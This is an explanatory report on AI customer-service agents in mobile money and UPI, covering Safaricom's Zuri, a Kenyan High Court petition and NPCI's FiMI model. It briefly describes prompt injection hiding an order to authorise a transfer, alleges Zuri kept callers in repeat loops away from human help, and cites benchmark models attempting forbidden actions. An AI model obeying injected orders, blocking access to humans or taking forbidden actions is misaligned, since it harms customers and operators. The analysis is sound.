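# Customer-facing AI agents in banking and mobile money in Africa and South Asia

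## What these agents do and why the setting matters

Banks, mobile-money companies and payment networks in Africa and South Asia increasingly use software to answer customers who cannot trace a payment, have sent money to the wrong person or want to stop a regular charge. Some of these programs are AI agents. They converse with customers using a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. They can also call tools, which means sending requests to the company's other systems, for example to look up a payment or cancel a standing instruction.

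Many of these customers have only one account. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), the yearly survey by the mobile industry association GSMA, cites World Bank data showing that almost 190 million adults in low- and middle-income countries relied on mobile money as their only formal account in 2024. In Sub-Saharan Africa, one adult in five did. When a payment from such an account goes wrong, the customer has no other formal account to draw on while the complaint is resolved.

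### How the money moves

Mobile money is an account held with a phone company or wallet provider and used by phone, often without a bank account or a smartphone. To deposit money, the customer gives cash to a cash agent, a shopkeeper who takes in and pays out cash for the service, and the cash agent sends the same amount of electronic value to the customer's account. To pay someone, the customer dials a short code or opens an app, enters the recipient's phone number and the amount, and confirms with a PIN. The money reaches the recipient's account within seconds, and the recipient can then withdraw it from a cash agent.

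Instant bank payment systems also let people send money by phone. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), run by the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), links banks so that a customer of one can pay a customer of another. The payer scans a code or types an address that stands for the payee's account, then confirms with a PIN. NPCI's central system instructs the payer's bank to debit the payer's account and the payee's bank to credit the payee's. The banks settle with each other later, but the payee can spend the money at once. Customers can also set up a mandate, a standing permission for automatic payments such as subscriptions or loan instalments. Later debits can then go through without the customer entering the PIN again.

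Completed payments are hard to undo in both systems, for much the same reason. With a card purchase, the shop's bank has usually agreed in advance to return the money if the cardholder wins a dispute. Normally nobody has agreed to do this for a transfer between two people, so the provider must take the money from the recipient's account, and the recipient may have sold goods for it. If providers reversed payments on request, a buyer could pay a shopkeeper, leave with the goods and then claim to have typed the wrong number. Providers therefore generally want the recipient's consent, or evidence good enough to act without it. Meanwhile, the recipient may withdraw the money, leaving nothing to return.

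Storchi counts 2.3 billion registered mobile-money accounts worldwide in 2025, of which customers used 593 million in a given month. Mobile money carried 125 billion transactions worth $2.1 trillion that year. Sub-Saharan Africa had 341 million of the monthly active accounts and $1.4 trillion of the value, while South Asia had 110 million and $304 billion. UPI handles payments at a higher rate. It passed 20 billion in August 2025 alone, and at that pace it would match the year's worldwide mobile-money transactions in a little over six months.

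The mobile-money totals work out at only about $17 a transaction, though, and the providers in the GSMA survey earned an average of $1.75 per active account in June 2025. A phone call with a human adviser, a member of staff who can use discretion on a customer's case, can cost a good part of that revenue. This is much of the appeal of automated customer service.

### From a script to a tool call

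A chatbot converses with customers but cannot act on an account. Older chatbots follow menus or fixed scripts. The word "balance" brings up a prepared paragraph about balances, and a sentence the script does not cover brings up the menu again. This is irritating, but the customer can see that the chatbot has failed. Newer chatbots use a language model to answer freely worded questions, and their failures are harder to spot because a wrong explanation of the refund rules reads as smoothly as a right one. When the operator connects the model to tools, it becomes an AI agent, and its mistakes can affect the customer's money.

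Such a system involves three parties. The developer trains the language model. The operator is the bank, mobile-money company or payment network that deploys the model to customers under its own instructions. Its standing instructions, called the system prompt, might set the AI agent's name, the topics it may discuss and the cases it must hand over. The customer does not see the system prompt and often cannot know whose model is producing the answers.

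In a hypothetical case, a market trader in Kisumu, in western Kenya, sends her mobile-money company a voice message, half in Swahili and half in English, saying that she sent 2,000 shillings to a wrong number ten minutes ago. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text. An error here affects every later step. If the text reads 200 instead of 2,000, the search for the payment may find the wrong one or none at all.

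The operator's software then sends the text to the language model, along with the system prompt, any earlier messages and a list of available tools. The AI agent first needs the company's rule on wrong-number payments. The model's training data may contain an old version of the rule or another company's, so a search program fetches the relevant passages from the operator's documents and adds them to the model's input.

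The model then writes a tool call, a structured request to another system, here for the account's outgoing payments in the last hour. The operator's software checks the request, runs it and returns the result, a completed payment of 2,000 shillings with the recipient's number. The model might then write another call to apply for a reversal, which returns a payment sent by mistake, or to put a hold on the money while the recipient still has it.

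That division of labour lets the operator set limits that hold whatever text the model produces, such as blocking access to any account except the trader's own. The limits matter because customers' messages are part of the model's input. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India (2025) describes an attack called prompt injection, in which somebody hides an order to authorise a transfer inside a routine query.

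The model then turns the result into a reply, which speech software may read aloud. Small errors in wording matter here too. A trader who hears "your money is back" instead of "we have asked for your money back" may stop chasing the payment. If the recipient has already withdrawn the cash, or insists that the trader owed it, the agent should escalate the case by handing it over to a human adviser. A good handover includes the conversation and the payment record, so that the trader does not have to start again.

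A common measure of success is the containment rate, the share of customer contacts that end without reaching a human adviser. Such a contact counts toward the rate whether the customer got her money back or gave up.

### Six kinds of dispute

The trader's problem is one of several that customers bring, and they differ a good deal in how much an AI agent could settle from records alone. An unauthorised payment is one the account holder did not make. It may follow a SIM swap, in which a criminal takes over a customer's phone number to gain control of the account tied to it. In an authorised-payment scam, the criminal deceives the customer into making the payment.

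| Dispute | Evidence needed | Speed needed | Discretion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed or pending payment | Status records from the sending and receiving sides | Hours, sooner if the customer needs the money that day | Little: the records normally settle it |
| Wrong recipient | Payment record, the number the customer meant to enter, the recipient's answer | Minutes, before the recipient withdraws | Some, if the recipient refuses or does not answer |
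| Unauthorised payment | Records of log-ins, devices and SIM changes | Minutes, to block the account before another debit | Considerable, if the operator suspects that the customer shared a PIN |
| Authorised-payment scam | The customer's account of events, the criminal's messages, other complaints about the recipient | Minutes | A great deal: the payment record looks normal |
| Merchant dispute | Proof of order and delivery, the seller's refund terms | Days | Considerable: two parties give conflicting accounts |
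| Unwanted mandate | The mandate record and the date of the next debit | Before the next debit | Little to cancel, more to refund past debits |

CGAP, a research group on financial services for poor people, reports that about a quarter of mobile-money account owners in Sub-Saharan Africa have sent money to the wrong person, and that half of them did not get it back. In surveys of people who use digital financial services, the share who had made this mistake was 25% in Burkina Faso, 27% in Côte d'Ivoire, 34% in Senegal and 35% in Kenya. These losses are common enough that placing holds even slightly faster would help many people, and an AI agent that answers at midnight could in principle do that.

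An unauthorised payment may have been made by someone else using the customer's phone. According to CGAP, only about a third of women with a phone in South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa have a PIN or password on it and can change it. A message from the right number is therefore weak proof that the account holder wrote it. If an AI agent's identity checks are loose, a thief can get into the account, but strict checks may lock out a customer whose phone has been stolen.

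Scams are harder for software to settle. In a 2024 GSMA study of mobile-money fraud that Storchi cites, schemes that deceive the victim ranked second, behind identity fraud and ahead of SIM swaps. The customer entered the correct PIN on their usual phone, so the operator's records contain little to distinguish the scam from an ordinary payment. The evidence comes mostly from the customer's description of what happened and from other victims' complaints. Merchant disputes pose a similar problem and may well become more common, since mobile-money payments to merchants rose 42% in 2025, to $155 billion.

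Vota (2026) argues in *3 Reasons African Mobile Money Programs Have a $1.7 Trillion AI Problem* that customer-service bots at Safaricom, MTN and Airtel suit routine questions but not cases where the customer's interest conflicts with the provider's. He adds that if reaching a human takes effort, that effort becomes a barrier to redress. This worry seems right, although his piece is an opinion essay and gives no figures on how many customers give up. The line between routine and adversarial cases is less clear than he suggests, because cancelling a mandate also costs somebody revenue, yet an AI agent with the right tool could do it in seconds. Much depends on which tools the operator has chosen to connect.

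### How many banks use AI, and for what

Automated customer service is already widespread in Africa. The OECD's *Harnessing AI in Finance for Financial Inclusion in Africa* describes financial providers across the continent using AI-powered chatbots and virtual assistants, with "varying degrees of success". Some of these work through WhatsApp or text messages for customers with basic phones. In 2024, Zambia's central bank launched an AI-driven system for handling financial complaints. The OECD doesn't give a count of providers, so the central banks of Kenya and India are better sources for numbers.

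The Central Bank of Kenya's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence in the Banking Sector* covered 125 institutions: 37 commercial banks, a mortgage lender, 14 microfinance banks, 70 digital lenders and three credit reference bureaus. The central bank sent out its questions in March 2025 and asked about the position at the end of 2024. Half of the institutions had adopted AI, including 66% of commercial banks. Of all the adopters, 65% used it for credit risk, 54% for cybersecurity and 43% for customer service. Those using it for customer service made up a little over a fifth of the whole sample, but 82% said they were likely to do so in future.

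The survey's "customer service" category does not separate scripted chatbots from AI agents with tools. Its sample also has no category for mobile-money companies, which is a serious gap in Kenya, where mobile money is widely used. The word "adopted" overstates how far most institutions have gone. When the central bank asked them to rank their own AI maturity, 54% chose the lowest level (early interest and a few experiments), and only 24% chose a level where they use AI in at least one business process.

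A later count, in the Central Bank of Kenya's *Banking Sector Innovation Survey 2025*, was much lower. By the end of 2025, 23% of 52 banks and microfinance banks had adopted AI, and 17% had adopted generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The two counts aren't directly comparable, so the lower figure doesn't show that banks are retreating from AI. The later survey had a different sample, and it asked about AI in a long list of technologies that a bank might have built into its operations and products. My best guess is that the lower figure is closer to the share of banks with AI in daily use.

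India's figures are similar. The Reserve Bank of India surveyed 612 banks and other financial firms between February and May 2025, and 127 of them, or 20.8%, were using or developing AI. Small co-operative banks pulled the average down. Customer support was the most common purpose, at 15.6% of 583 applications, but most firms relied on simple rule-based or moderately complex models. In a separate survey of 76 firms, two-thirds were exploring generative AI, mostly in experiments, and they were reluctant to let customers use it directly. Both Indian surveys are now more than a year old, and the field changes quickly.

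### What "weakly regulated" means

These countries do have rules, and several have detailed ones on payments. More than 60% of the mobile-money providers in the GSMA survey said that consumer-protection rules had become "more enabling", but that answer measures how easily providers can do business and gives little information about what happens to a customer with a complaint. A market is weakly regulated, in the sense that matters for AI agents, if a customer whom an agent has misled or failed cannot count in practice on getting the mistake put right. That can happen in four ways, and a country may do well on one and badly on another.

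Existing rules may not deal with AI. In India, the Reserve Bank's committee found that its consumer-protection circulars do not specifically cover AI risks, although their principles apply. The committee also wanted it made clear that a bank using another company's model remains responsible under its own risk policies. But it found that existing agreements do not explicitly cover AI-specific accountability when a bank outsources a whole service and the contractor uses AI to deliver it. This matters in Kenya too, where 40% of AI adopters outsourced development and 59% had no AI policy. In Kenya, 93% of surveyed institutions asked the central bank for guidance, and Business Today reported that the central bank was finalising a guidance note. The country's data-protection regulator, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, has since published its own *Guidance Note on Artificial Intelligence*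 (2026).

Enforcement may be weak even where a rule exists. A supervisor needs records to establish what an AI agent told a customer, but only 18% of the 127 Indian firms using or developing AI kept audit logs, and 14% carried out regular audits. Vota looked for independent evaluations that judged the AI systems in African mobile money by what happened to users, and found none.

Customers may get redress too late for it to help. In a 2025 survey of bank customers reported by Khusoko, a Kenyan website, one in five said banks only sometimes resolved complaints within two days, and one in twelve said they rarely did. Two days is a reasonable wait for a merchant dispute but far too long for a wrong-number payment.

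Finally, customers may not know what they are entitled to. Direct evidence of this is harder to find, but CGAP's surveys provide some indirect evidence. In Burkina Faso, 32% of users of digital financial services need help to use them, as do 17% in Côte d'Ivoire and 16% in Senegal. Someone who depends on a relative or a cash agent to make a payment is unlikely to know the deadline for disputing it, and will probably take the AI agent's first answer as the company's final decision.

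## Safaricom's assistant Zuri and the petition in Kenya's High Court

Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, runs the mobile-money service M-PESA. Customers who call or message the company with a problem usually reach Zuri, an automated assistant, before a human adviser. Victor Odhiambo has challenged this arrangement in Kenya's High Court. Muthoni (2026) described his petition in *Safaricom's Zuri on trial*, an April article in The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper that had seen the court papers.

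### From menu prompts to generative AI

Safaricom launched Zuri in 2018 on Telegram and Facebook Messenger. Zuri could sell airtime and data, show balances, cancel paid text-message subscriptions and take requests for M-PESA reversals. In its launch notice, Safaricom called Zuri an AI assistant that would learn from its conversations, and said the company had been promoting self-service to reduce calls to its call centres.

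Maina (2018), in *Safaricom’s Zuri Bot Brings Customer Service to Messaging Apps*, tried Zuri and found that the whole conversation consisted of following prompts. To request a reversal, a customer opened the reversal menu and pasted in the transaction code from the M-PESA confirmation message. Maina liked this feature best, but he had never had a payment to reverse, so he could judge only how easy it was to make the request.

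The early Zuri could act on an account but followed a script, so it was neither a chatbot nor an AI agent as defined earlier. The script had an advantage for reversals because a transaction code identifies one payment exactly, whereas a caller who describes the payment aloud depends on software to recognise the words.

Zuri later spread to WhatsApp and Safaricom's phone lines. Chenze (2020), in *Safaricom’s Zuri bot now accessible via WhatsApp*, reported that it arrived on WhatsApp in March 2020. Muthoni dates Safaricom's announcement of a WhatsApp expansion to August 2025, but that may have been a relaunch. By the time of the petition, customers who dialled Safaricom's main care numbers, 100 and 234, also reached Zuri. The phone lines matter more than the WhatsApp date because calling is the obvious choice for someone who has no smartphone or has just lost money.

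It is hard to tell how many people use Zuri, because most of the large figures published about it count something else. The launch notice mentioned 17 million customers, and People Daily's *How you can now engage Safaricom on WhatsApp* gave a figure of over 20 million. Both figures count Safaricom's mobile-data users, who could have used Zuri but did not necessarily do so. Muthoni reports Safaricom's claim that Zuri serves at least 20 million subscribers, which may well repeat the earlier 20 million figure.

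Actual use was much lower, at least in the early years. Safaricom's *2021 Sustainable Business Report* (2021) gives the total number of people who had ever used Zuri as 102,227 in March 2019, 446,417 a year later and 1,960,617 in March 2021. Zuri was then handling 10,366 interactions a day across all its tasks. Use has presumably grown a great deal since Safaricom put Zuri on its phone lines, but the company's recent statements give no comparable count.

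Safaricom has also been vague about the technology. In a June 2025 announcement that Amazon published, Safaricom said it was using Zuri to reduce traffic to its call centre and had access to language models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers. Neither company named the model behind Zuri. They published an F1 score of up to 89% for a separate system that detects scams. This score falls both when the system misses a scam and when it flags an honest payment. They published no such figure for Zuri, although an assistant that misunderstands a report of fraud can also cost a customer money.

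*Safaricom Steps Up AI Investments as Tech Spending Hits Sh10.4 Billion* (Musoba, November 2026) describes Safaricom as expanding generative AI through Zuri and extending AI into call handling. Zuri is now an AI agent if its language model can start a reversal itself, but it is closer to a chatbot with a form attached if the model only converses and the old menu still handles reversals. Safaricom's public statements don't make clear which is the case.

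In March 2025, Safaricom's chief executive, Peter Ndegwa, said that AI would help people perform better and would not replace them, as Etyang (2025) reported in *How Safaricom is integrating AI to offer customers top notch service experience*. Nine days later, Kipkemoi (2025), in *How M-PESA has tackled fraud, security worries*, reported Ndegwa's forecast that AI would handle 70% of customer resolutions by 2027. Both statements can be true if Safaricom moves its staff to harder cases. The meaning of the 70% figure depends on what the company counts as a resolution, since a target like this can simply reward a high containment rate, the share of queries that never reach a human agent.

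### What Odhiambo alleges

Odhiambo mainly argues that customers who dial the main care numbers have no "clear, guaranteed, or reasonably accessible pathway" to a human who can use discretion. He alleges that between July 2025 and February 2026, Zuri repeatedly failed to process queries and kept apologising and asking callers to repeat themselves. According to the petition, people who had sent money to a wrong number or been defrauded suffered "prolonged or permanent financial loss" because they could not reach a human in time. He adds that the lack of a non-digital alternative especially disadvantages rural customers, older people, people with disabilities and those with little digital experience.

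He also describes Zuri's alleged failure to tell an emergency from a routine query as algorithmic bias. The label doesn't fit very well, because bias normally means that a system treats some groups worse than others, while poor triage could harm any caller with an urgent problem. His point about older and disabled customers is closer to a bias claim. To support it, he would need to show that Zuri fails them more often, or that they find it harder to get help elsewhere when it fails.

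The petition covers more than customer service. Odhiambo objects to how Safaricom sets borrowing limits on Fuliza, the M-PESA overdraft, and says customers can neither see the criteria nor challenge the result. He also alleges that Safaricom shares customers' information with third parties without consent in some cases of SIM swap and deception. Besides Safaricom, he has sued the Attorney-General, the communications and competition regulators, and a consumer-protection committee.

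These are allegations, and Muthoni's article does not include the number of callers affected or the amount they lost. Safaricom's call records could supply both figures, and would show how long each caller spent with Zuri, whether a human adviser ever answered, and whether the money was still in the recipient's account when the customer first called. The last point is especially important because a faster answer would not have saved money the recipient had already withdrawn.

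In its 2021 report, Safaricom said it had revised its phone menus to shorten the route to a human. The company evidently knew that this route mattered to customers, and if Odhiambo's claim about human advisers is right, it later made the route longer or less certain.

Safaricom could answer that customers have other ways to report a problem. For fraud, Kipkemoi lists a call to customer service, a tab in the Safaricom app, a text message to 333 that works from any phone, and the short code \*334#. These would help someone who knows about them and only needs to report the fraud. They answer Odhiambo's main complaint less well, because a text message doesn't put the customer in touch with anyone who can use discretion.

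Muthoni's article includes no reply from Safaricom, and there appears to have been no public response or ruling by early December 2026. It is also unclear who is suing. Six days after Muthoni's article, HapaKenya (2026), a Kenyan website, described a very similar case but named the petitioner as Benedict Kabugi Ndung'u. It said he wanted a forensic audit of Safaricom's AI systems and a temporary halt to automated decisions. This could be a second suit or a mix-up, because a Benedict Kabugi brought an earlier privacy case against the company, as reported in The Standard's *Subscriber sues Safaricom for breach of rights, seeks damages worth Sh100m*. In May, an opinion piece on HapaKenya (2026) stated as fact that users were trapped in loops with bots, but it gave no cases or figures.

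### Does Zuri make decisions?

Kenya has no law specifically on AI, although a senator has sponsored a bill, so Odhiambo relies on more general rules. One is section 35 of the Data Protection Act 2019, which gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal effects or significantly affect them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions the person has consented to. A company that makes a solely automated decision with such effects must notify the person in writing. The person can then ask the company to reconsider or to make a new decision that is not solely automated.

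The difficulty for Odhiambo is the word "decision". Suppose that the trader in Kisumu asks Zuri to reverse her 2,000 shillings, and software refuses without any employee looking at the case. That is a decision in any ordinary sense, and the loss could well be significant for her. If Zuri passes the request to an employee who considers it and refuses, section 35 probably doesn't apply, because the decision was not solely automated. (An employee who approved whatever the software recommended would make this much less clear.)

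If Zuri wrongly tells a customer that Safaricom cannot reverse payments to a wrong number, the customer may give up just as she would after a refusal, even though nobody has decided anything about her money. If Zuri only keeps asking her to repeat herself, there is no outcome for anyone to reconsider.

The repeat loop is central to the petition, but it fits section 35 least well. Odhiambo's best argument is probably that keeping a caller in the automated queue is itself a decision by the system, and that in an emergency it amounts to a refusal. A court might accept this where the delay predictably costs people money, but taken further, the argument would make every phone menu that routes calls a decision-maker.

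On this reading, an assistant that can approve and refuse reversals falls more clearly under section 35 than one that cannot interpret requests, so a company could, oddly, reduce its legal exposure by deploying a less capable system. The section is a much stronger basis for challenging Fuliza, where software apparently sets a borrowing limit that binds the customer.

Odhiambo also relies on Article 47 of the Constitution, which gives everyone the right to administrative action that is "expeditious, efficient, lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair". It also entitles people whose rights are harmed by such action to written reasons. Article 47 suits a complaint about delay better than section 35 does, because it covers how quickly and fairly a body acts as well as what it decides.

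Safaricom's status as a company is the obstacle, because people usually associate administrative action with government offices. But the Fair Administrative Action Act 2015, which puts Article 47 into effect, defines the term to include an act, omission or decision by any person or body that affects someone's legal rights or interests. Leaving a fraud victim in a loop could count as an omission. A judge may still hesitate to accept this, since the same reasoning would let customers bring a constitutional claim against almost any business that ignored a complaint.

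Article 46, on consumer rights, looks like an easier basis for a claim. It expressly covers services from private companies and protects consumers' economic interests, and Odhiambo would not have to show that Zuri had decided anything. Muthoni's account of the petition doesn't mention Article 46.

### A wrong number, minute by minute

This timeline makes the allegation about delay easier to assess. In it, the Kisumu trader calls Safaricom instead of sending a voice message. The times are illustrative.

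| Minutes after sending | What the trader does | Where the money is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Confirms the payment with her PIN | In the stranger's account within seconds |
| 1 | Reads the confirmation message and sees the wrong name | Still in the account |
| 2 | Phones the stranger, who doesn't answer | Still in the account |
| 4 | Calls 100 and explains the problem to Zuri | Still in the account, but the stranger has seen the message |
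| 6 | Repeats herself for the third time | The stranger is walking to a cash agent |
| 10 | Hangs up and calls again | Withdrawn |

The recipient can withdraw the money at a nearby cash agent. M-PESA had 298,890 of them in March 2025, according to Safaricom's *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). The recipient can also send the money on to a third person without travelling.

Phoning the recipient is a sensible first step, but fraud has made it less likely to work. Kipkemoi describes a teacher who received a fake message saying that 9,000 shillings had arrived in her account. A caller then begged her to return the money, saying he had sent it by mistake and needed it for a patient in hospital. People who know this trick have good reason to distrust a stranger who calls about a wrong number, and the trader's honest call would sound much the same.

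The best chance to save the money therefore comes at minute four. If Zuri takes the transaction code and the operator's system places a hold at once, the recipient can't withdraw the money, and a human adviser can deal with any dispute later. If the request only joins a queue, getting through to Zuri helps the trader very little. Dishonest buyers could abuse holds, as they could reversals, but a short hold that lapses unless the sender's claim proves valid would limit the harm.

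Human advisers alone did not solve this problem in the past. CGAP's *Safaricom Launches Feature to Stop Erroneous Transfers*, from 2015, reports that, before Zuri existed, M-PESA customers waited on hold for long periods. In most cases the recipient had withdrawn the money or passed it on before the sender got through, and the sender could then only go to the police and the courts. But the same article quotes a Safaricom director who said that the company resolved most reversal requests successfully. She may have meant that staff closed the case, or CGAP may have been describing the more difficult calls. Either way, customers seem to have lost money because they could not reach a human quickly, as allegedly still happens with Zuri.

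This weakens part of Odhiambo's argument. A guaranteed route to a human adviser would help little if it led to a twenty-minute queue. When a customer sends money to the wrong number, an automated system that immediately placed a hold on the payment would probably save more money than a human adviser who answered after the recipient had withdrawn the cash.

Slow answers also give criminals opportunities. Kipkemoi describes another case, in which a man was accused in court of tricking a cash agent out of 42,700 shillings by pretending to make a withdrawal, saying the money had gone to a wrong number, and asking her to call Safaricom for a reversal. When the supposed customer-care calls went unanswered, she followed his instructions instead and sent him everything she had.

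### Showing the name before the money moves

Safaricom has also tried to prevent wrong-number payments. In 2015 it introduced Hakikisha, Swahili for "confirm" or "verify", a screen that shows the recipient's name before the payment goes through. According to CGAP, the first version appeared after the customer had entered a PIN, and the payment went ahead unless the customer dialled 1 within 15 seconds.

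The countdown was poorly designed for people who read slowly or had already put the phone away. An M-PESA product manager told the news site TechCabal that many customers hadn't known what to do. Safaricom replaced the countdown with a Yes or No question, so the payment goes ahead only if the customer confirms it. According to TechCabal's *Safaricom’s big fix*, daily reversal requests fell from 12,000 to 4,000 after the change.

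The new question may not have caused all of the two-thirds drop, which is very large for a change to one screen. CGAP's 2015 article gives the same figure of 12,000 a day for calls about reversals around the time Hakikisha first appeared. If TechCabal's starting point is that old number, the drop took place over roughly a decade, in which Safaricom also introduced Zuri and customers became more experienced. The 2015 figure also counts calls, so it may include several from one customer about the same payment. Requests can also fall because customers find them harder to make.

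However, M-PESA grew from 21.7 million customers in 2015 to 34 million in late 2024, so if the baseline does date from 2015, requests per customer fell by almost 80%. The mechanism is also plausible, since a confused or distracted customer used to send the money by default and now sends nothing. The redesign probably accounts for a good part of the fall, though nobody can say how much.

Prevention on this scale is difficult for an assistant to match. A drop of 8,000 requests a day means almost three million fewer a year. Those customers don't have to recover money before the recipient withdraws it from a cash agent, whereas even an excellent AI agent would be too late in some cases. Hakikisha also needs no language model and carries no risk of errors caused by a customer's accent.

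Some people began using the screen to look up the name behind a phone number without paying anything, so Safaricom capped such checks at five a day. CGAP had warned in 2015 that fraudsters could use the names in SIM swaps and other scams. The screen also doesn't help customers who can't read the name, and it does little for victims of authorised-payment scams, who may expect the name that appears.

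AI could also help prevent mistaken payments. HapaKenya's opinion piece calls for Safaricom to overhaul its use of AI, but praises a system that flags incorrect M-PESA transactions before they go through. A warning that the customer has never paid this number, but often pays one that differs by a single digit, might catch mistakes that customers miss when they quickly tap "Yes".

Safaricom reported 37.15 billion M-PESA transactions in its annual report for the year to March 2025, or about 100 million a day. With 4,000 daily requests remaining, roughly one transaction in 25,000 leads to a request. Over a year, however, the requests add up to about one for every 25 monthly customers.

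Human advisers could also handle this many requests. If each request took ten minutes, about 95 advisers spending seven hours a day on them could deal with them all. Safaricom would need more to cover nights and busy periods, and fraud cases would take longer. But the group employs 6,777 people, and Musoba reports that it earned net income of 58.2 billion shillings in the six months to September 2026. Safaricom would find it hard to argue that it can't afford to give every customer a route to a human adviser, at least for wrong-number payments.

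## India's UPI Help and the language model behind it

Safaricom has not named the model behind Zuri, but NPCI, which runs India's UPI, has been far more open about UPI Help, its customer-service system. *FiMI* (short for Finance Model for India), by Kathar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), describes the language model NPCI built for UPI Help, including the training data, a first design that failed and the test scores. The paper's 41 authors come from NPCI and the chipmaker Nvidia, so the developer is evaluating its own model, but the paper gives enough detail for outsiders to check some of the claims.

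### From complaint form to AI agent

NPCI launched the first UPI Help in March 2021 as a complaint form in BHIM, its own payment app. A customer could check on a pending payment, report money that had not arrived or complain about a merchant. As with the early Zuri, customers had to find the right menu themselves.

The AI version followed in October 2025, when NPCI unveiled it at Global Fintech Fest, a yearly industry conference in Mumbai (Inc42, *NPCI Announces Four New UPI Launches During GFF Day 2*, 2025). According to Outlook Money, NPCI began with a limited group of customers, who reached UPI Help through their banks or through DigiSaathi, a helpline for digital payments. Access through UPI apps was to come later, so the service was at first missing from the apps where most UPI payments are made. PhonePe and Google Pay together handle over 80% of UPI transactions, according to The Next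 Web (2026).

UPI Help was still a pilot in February 2026, when NPCI announced FiMI at a summit in New Delhi. Millennium Post's *NPCI announces domain-specific AI language Model FiMI built for India’s payments ecosystem* (2026) says it covers payment disputes, mandates and questions about the rules. CIOL (2026), an Indian technology site, says it supports languages including English, Hindi and Telugu.

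By June, NPCI's chief executive, Dilip Asbe, was saying that FiMI served over a million users for cancelling mandates and resolving issues, The Next Web reported. That is about one in 500 of the more than 504 million UPI consumers counted by the consultancy BCG, though still a lot of people for a pilot. Asbe's figure could mean a million people since the launch or in a typical month, and it doesn't separate those whose problem UPI Help solved from those who gave up.

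Paytm's blog post *NPCI Introduces ‘UPI HELP’ for Unified Mandate Management and Service Complaint Tracking* describes the model as a learning system that should improve with use. But a language model doesn't learn just from talking to customers. Someone has to collect the conversations and retrain it, and NPCI has been wary of training on people's real words.

### Sub-agents and tools

UPI Help splits the work among several specialised sub-agents, a design that Kathar and colleagues call a swarm. One sub-agent handles complaints about payments and another handles mandates. In the original design, a third enforced the safety rules. Each sub-agent has its own instructions and tools, with more than 20 tools in all. The sub-agents connect to NPCI's systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to other software. The protocol also lets one sub-agent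 call another as if it were a tool.

Six of them handle the main payment and mandate tasks. One looks up a payment. The others list a customer's mandates, fetch the details of a single mandate, pause it, restart it or revoke it. A paused mandate keeps its terms and can start again later, but revoking is permanent.

A tailor in Lucknow, for example, might see that a video subscription will charge her 299 rupees tomorrow and type "autopay band kar do" (roughly, "stop the autopay"). The system has to recognise that her request is about a mandate and pass it to the right sub-agent, which lists her mandates and finds three. It asks which one she means, fetches the details and then has to decide whether to pause or revoke it, because her message could mean either. After the tool call, it must tell her accurately what happened. A mistake at any step can leave the charge in place or stop the wrong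 payment.

None of the six tools can return money or place a hold on it. If a payment has failed, UPI Help can look up its status, explain when the refund is due and register a complaint, but the banks still have to move the money. UPI Help could do little for someone like the trader in Kisumu, whose money has reached a stranger. The tools' limits also reduce the damage it can do, which at worst is probably revoking the wrong mandate, such as one for an insurance premium, without the customer noticing until the cover has lapsed.

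### Why prompting alone failed

NPCI's first prototype used a general-purpose model with long instructions meant to make it an expert on UPI. The complaints sub-agent needed a system prompt of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), or 7,000 including its tool descriptions. The mandate sub-agent needed about 3,000. A separate language model then checked each query for safety, which took another 5,000 tokens.

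So a complaint about a payment could involve 12,000 tokens of fixed text. Three-quarters of the user queries that NPCI analysed had fewer than 40 words, so the fixed text was more than a hundred times as long as a typical question. UPI carried over 24 billion payments in August 2026, according to News On AIR's *PM Modi says, UPI is undisputed champion of India’s fintech success story* (2026). If one payment in 10,000 led to one message, the fixed text alone would come to almost 29 billion tokens a month. The fixed text also made customers wait longer for an answer.

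The prototype did not work well enough to justify the expense. It identified what the customer wanted only about 70% of the time unless the query was unusually explicit, and NPCI's analysis had found that real queries are short, abrupt and often misspelled. It also handled mandates so badly that several of the tools were effectively unusable.

This is good evidence against that prototype, and weaker evidence against prompting in general. In *Navital Gym*, Bathla (2026) gave newer models written rules and tools for 50 simulated UPI tasks, including failed payments, scam requests and five mandate cases. His totals imply that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved all 50 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 47. Of the cheaper models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 39 and Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 26, or 32 if a formatting mistake in its answers is ignored.

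Bathla's exact scores deserve some caution because his rules are a simplified version of UPI's, and he runs a company that sells private evaluations and receives credits from Anthropic. Still, a strong enough model can apparently handle many such tasks from instructions alone. NPCI could not easily have used such a model. When it was choosing a model to write training data, its experts rated GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest, but it ruled both out because they run only in their developers' clouds, which conflicted with its compliance requirements. The same objection would presumably apply to Claude.

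NPCI's argument is therefore mostly about small models that an operator can run on its own computers. Bathla's results support it. He trained a model less than a third the size of FiMI on UPI tasks, and it solved 73 of 75 new cases in which a payment had failed but the money had left the account. It attempted a forbidden action in 3 of the 118 tasks where the rules forbade one, compared with 36 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and none for Claude Sonnet 5.5. However, he didn't train it on mandates, which are where FiMI has the most trouble.

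### Training on invented conversations

NPCI started from Mistral Small 24B, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. It first trained the model further on 68 billion tokens of general and financial text in English and Hindi. It then trained the model to follow instructions, mostly with mathematics and programming problems. After that, it trained the model for UPI Help's own work on about 108,000 synthetic conversations.

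NPCI studied social media posts to see how people describe their problems, but decided against training on them because even anonymised posts might let somebody identify the writer. For this last stage, staff instead wrote about 600 conversations by hand. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, then generated 183,000 more modelled on these. Software removed 30,000 with formatting errors, and another language model, Qwen3-235B, rejected about 45,000 for faults such as invented facts or skipped steps.

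Of the conversations that remained, 41,000 concerned payments, 32,000 concerned mandates and 5,000 were for teaching safety. Generating conversations with a model is a sensible way to teach tool calls, since software can check whether a call has the right name and format. It is less reliable for teaching what customers are like, because one model generated the customers and another screened the results. Any problem that NPCI's staff did not anticipate and the models did not generate would be missing from the training.

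NPCI also found that using only UPI conversations in the last stage of training cut the model's score on a standard test of following instructions from 79% to about 12%. Such a model would soon cause problems for an operator, who changes the system prompt whenever a rule or refund deadline changes and needs the model to follow the new instructions. NPCI's final mixture was 60% UPI conversations, 25% financial questions and answers and 15% general instructions, which brought the score back up to 74%.

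### What the F1 scores mean for a customer

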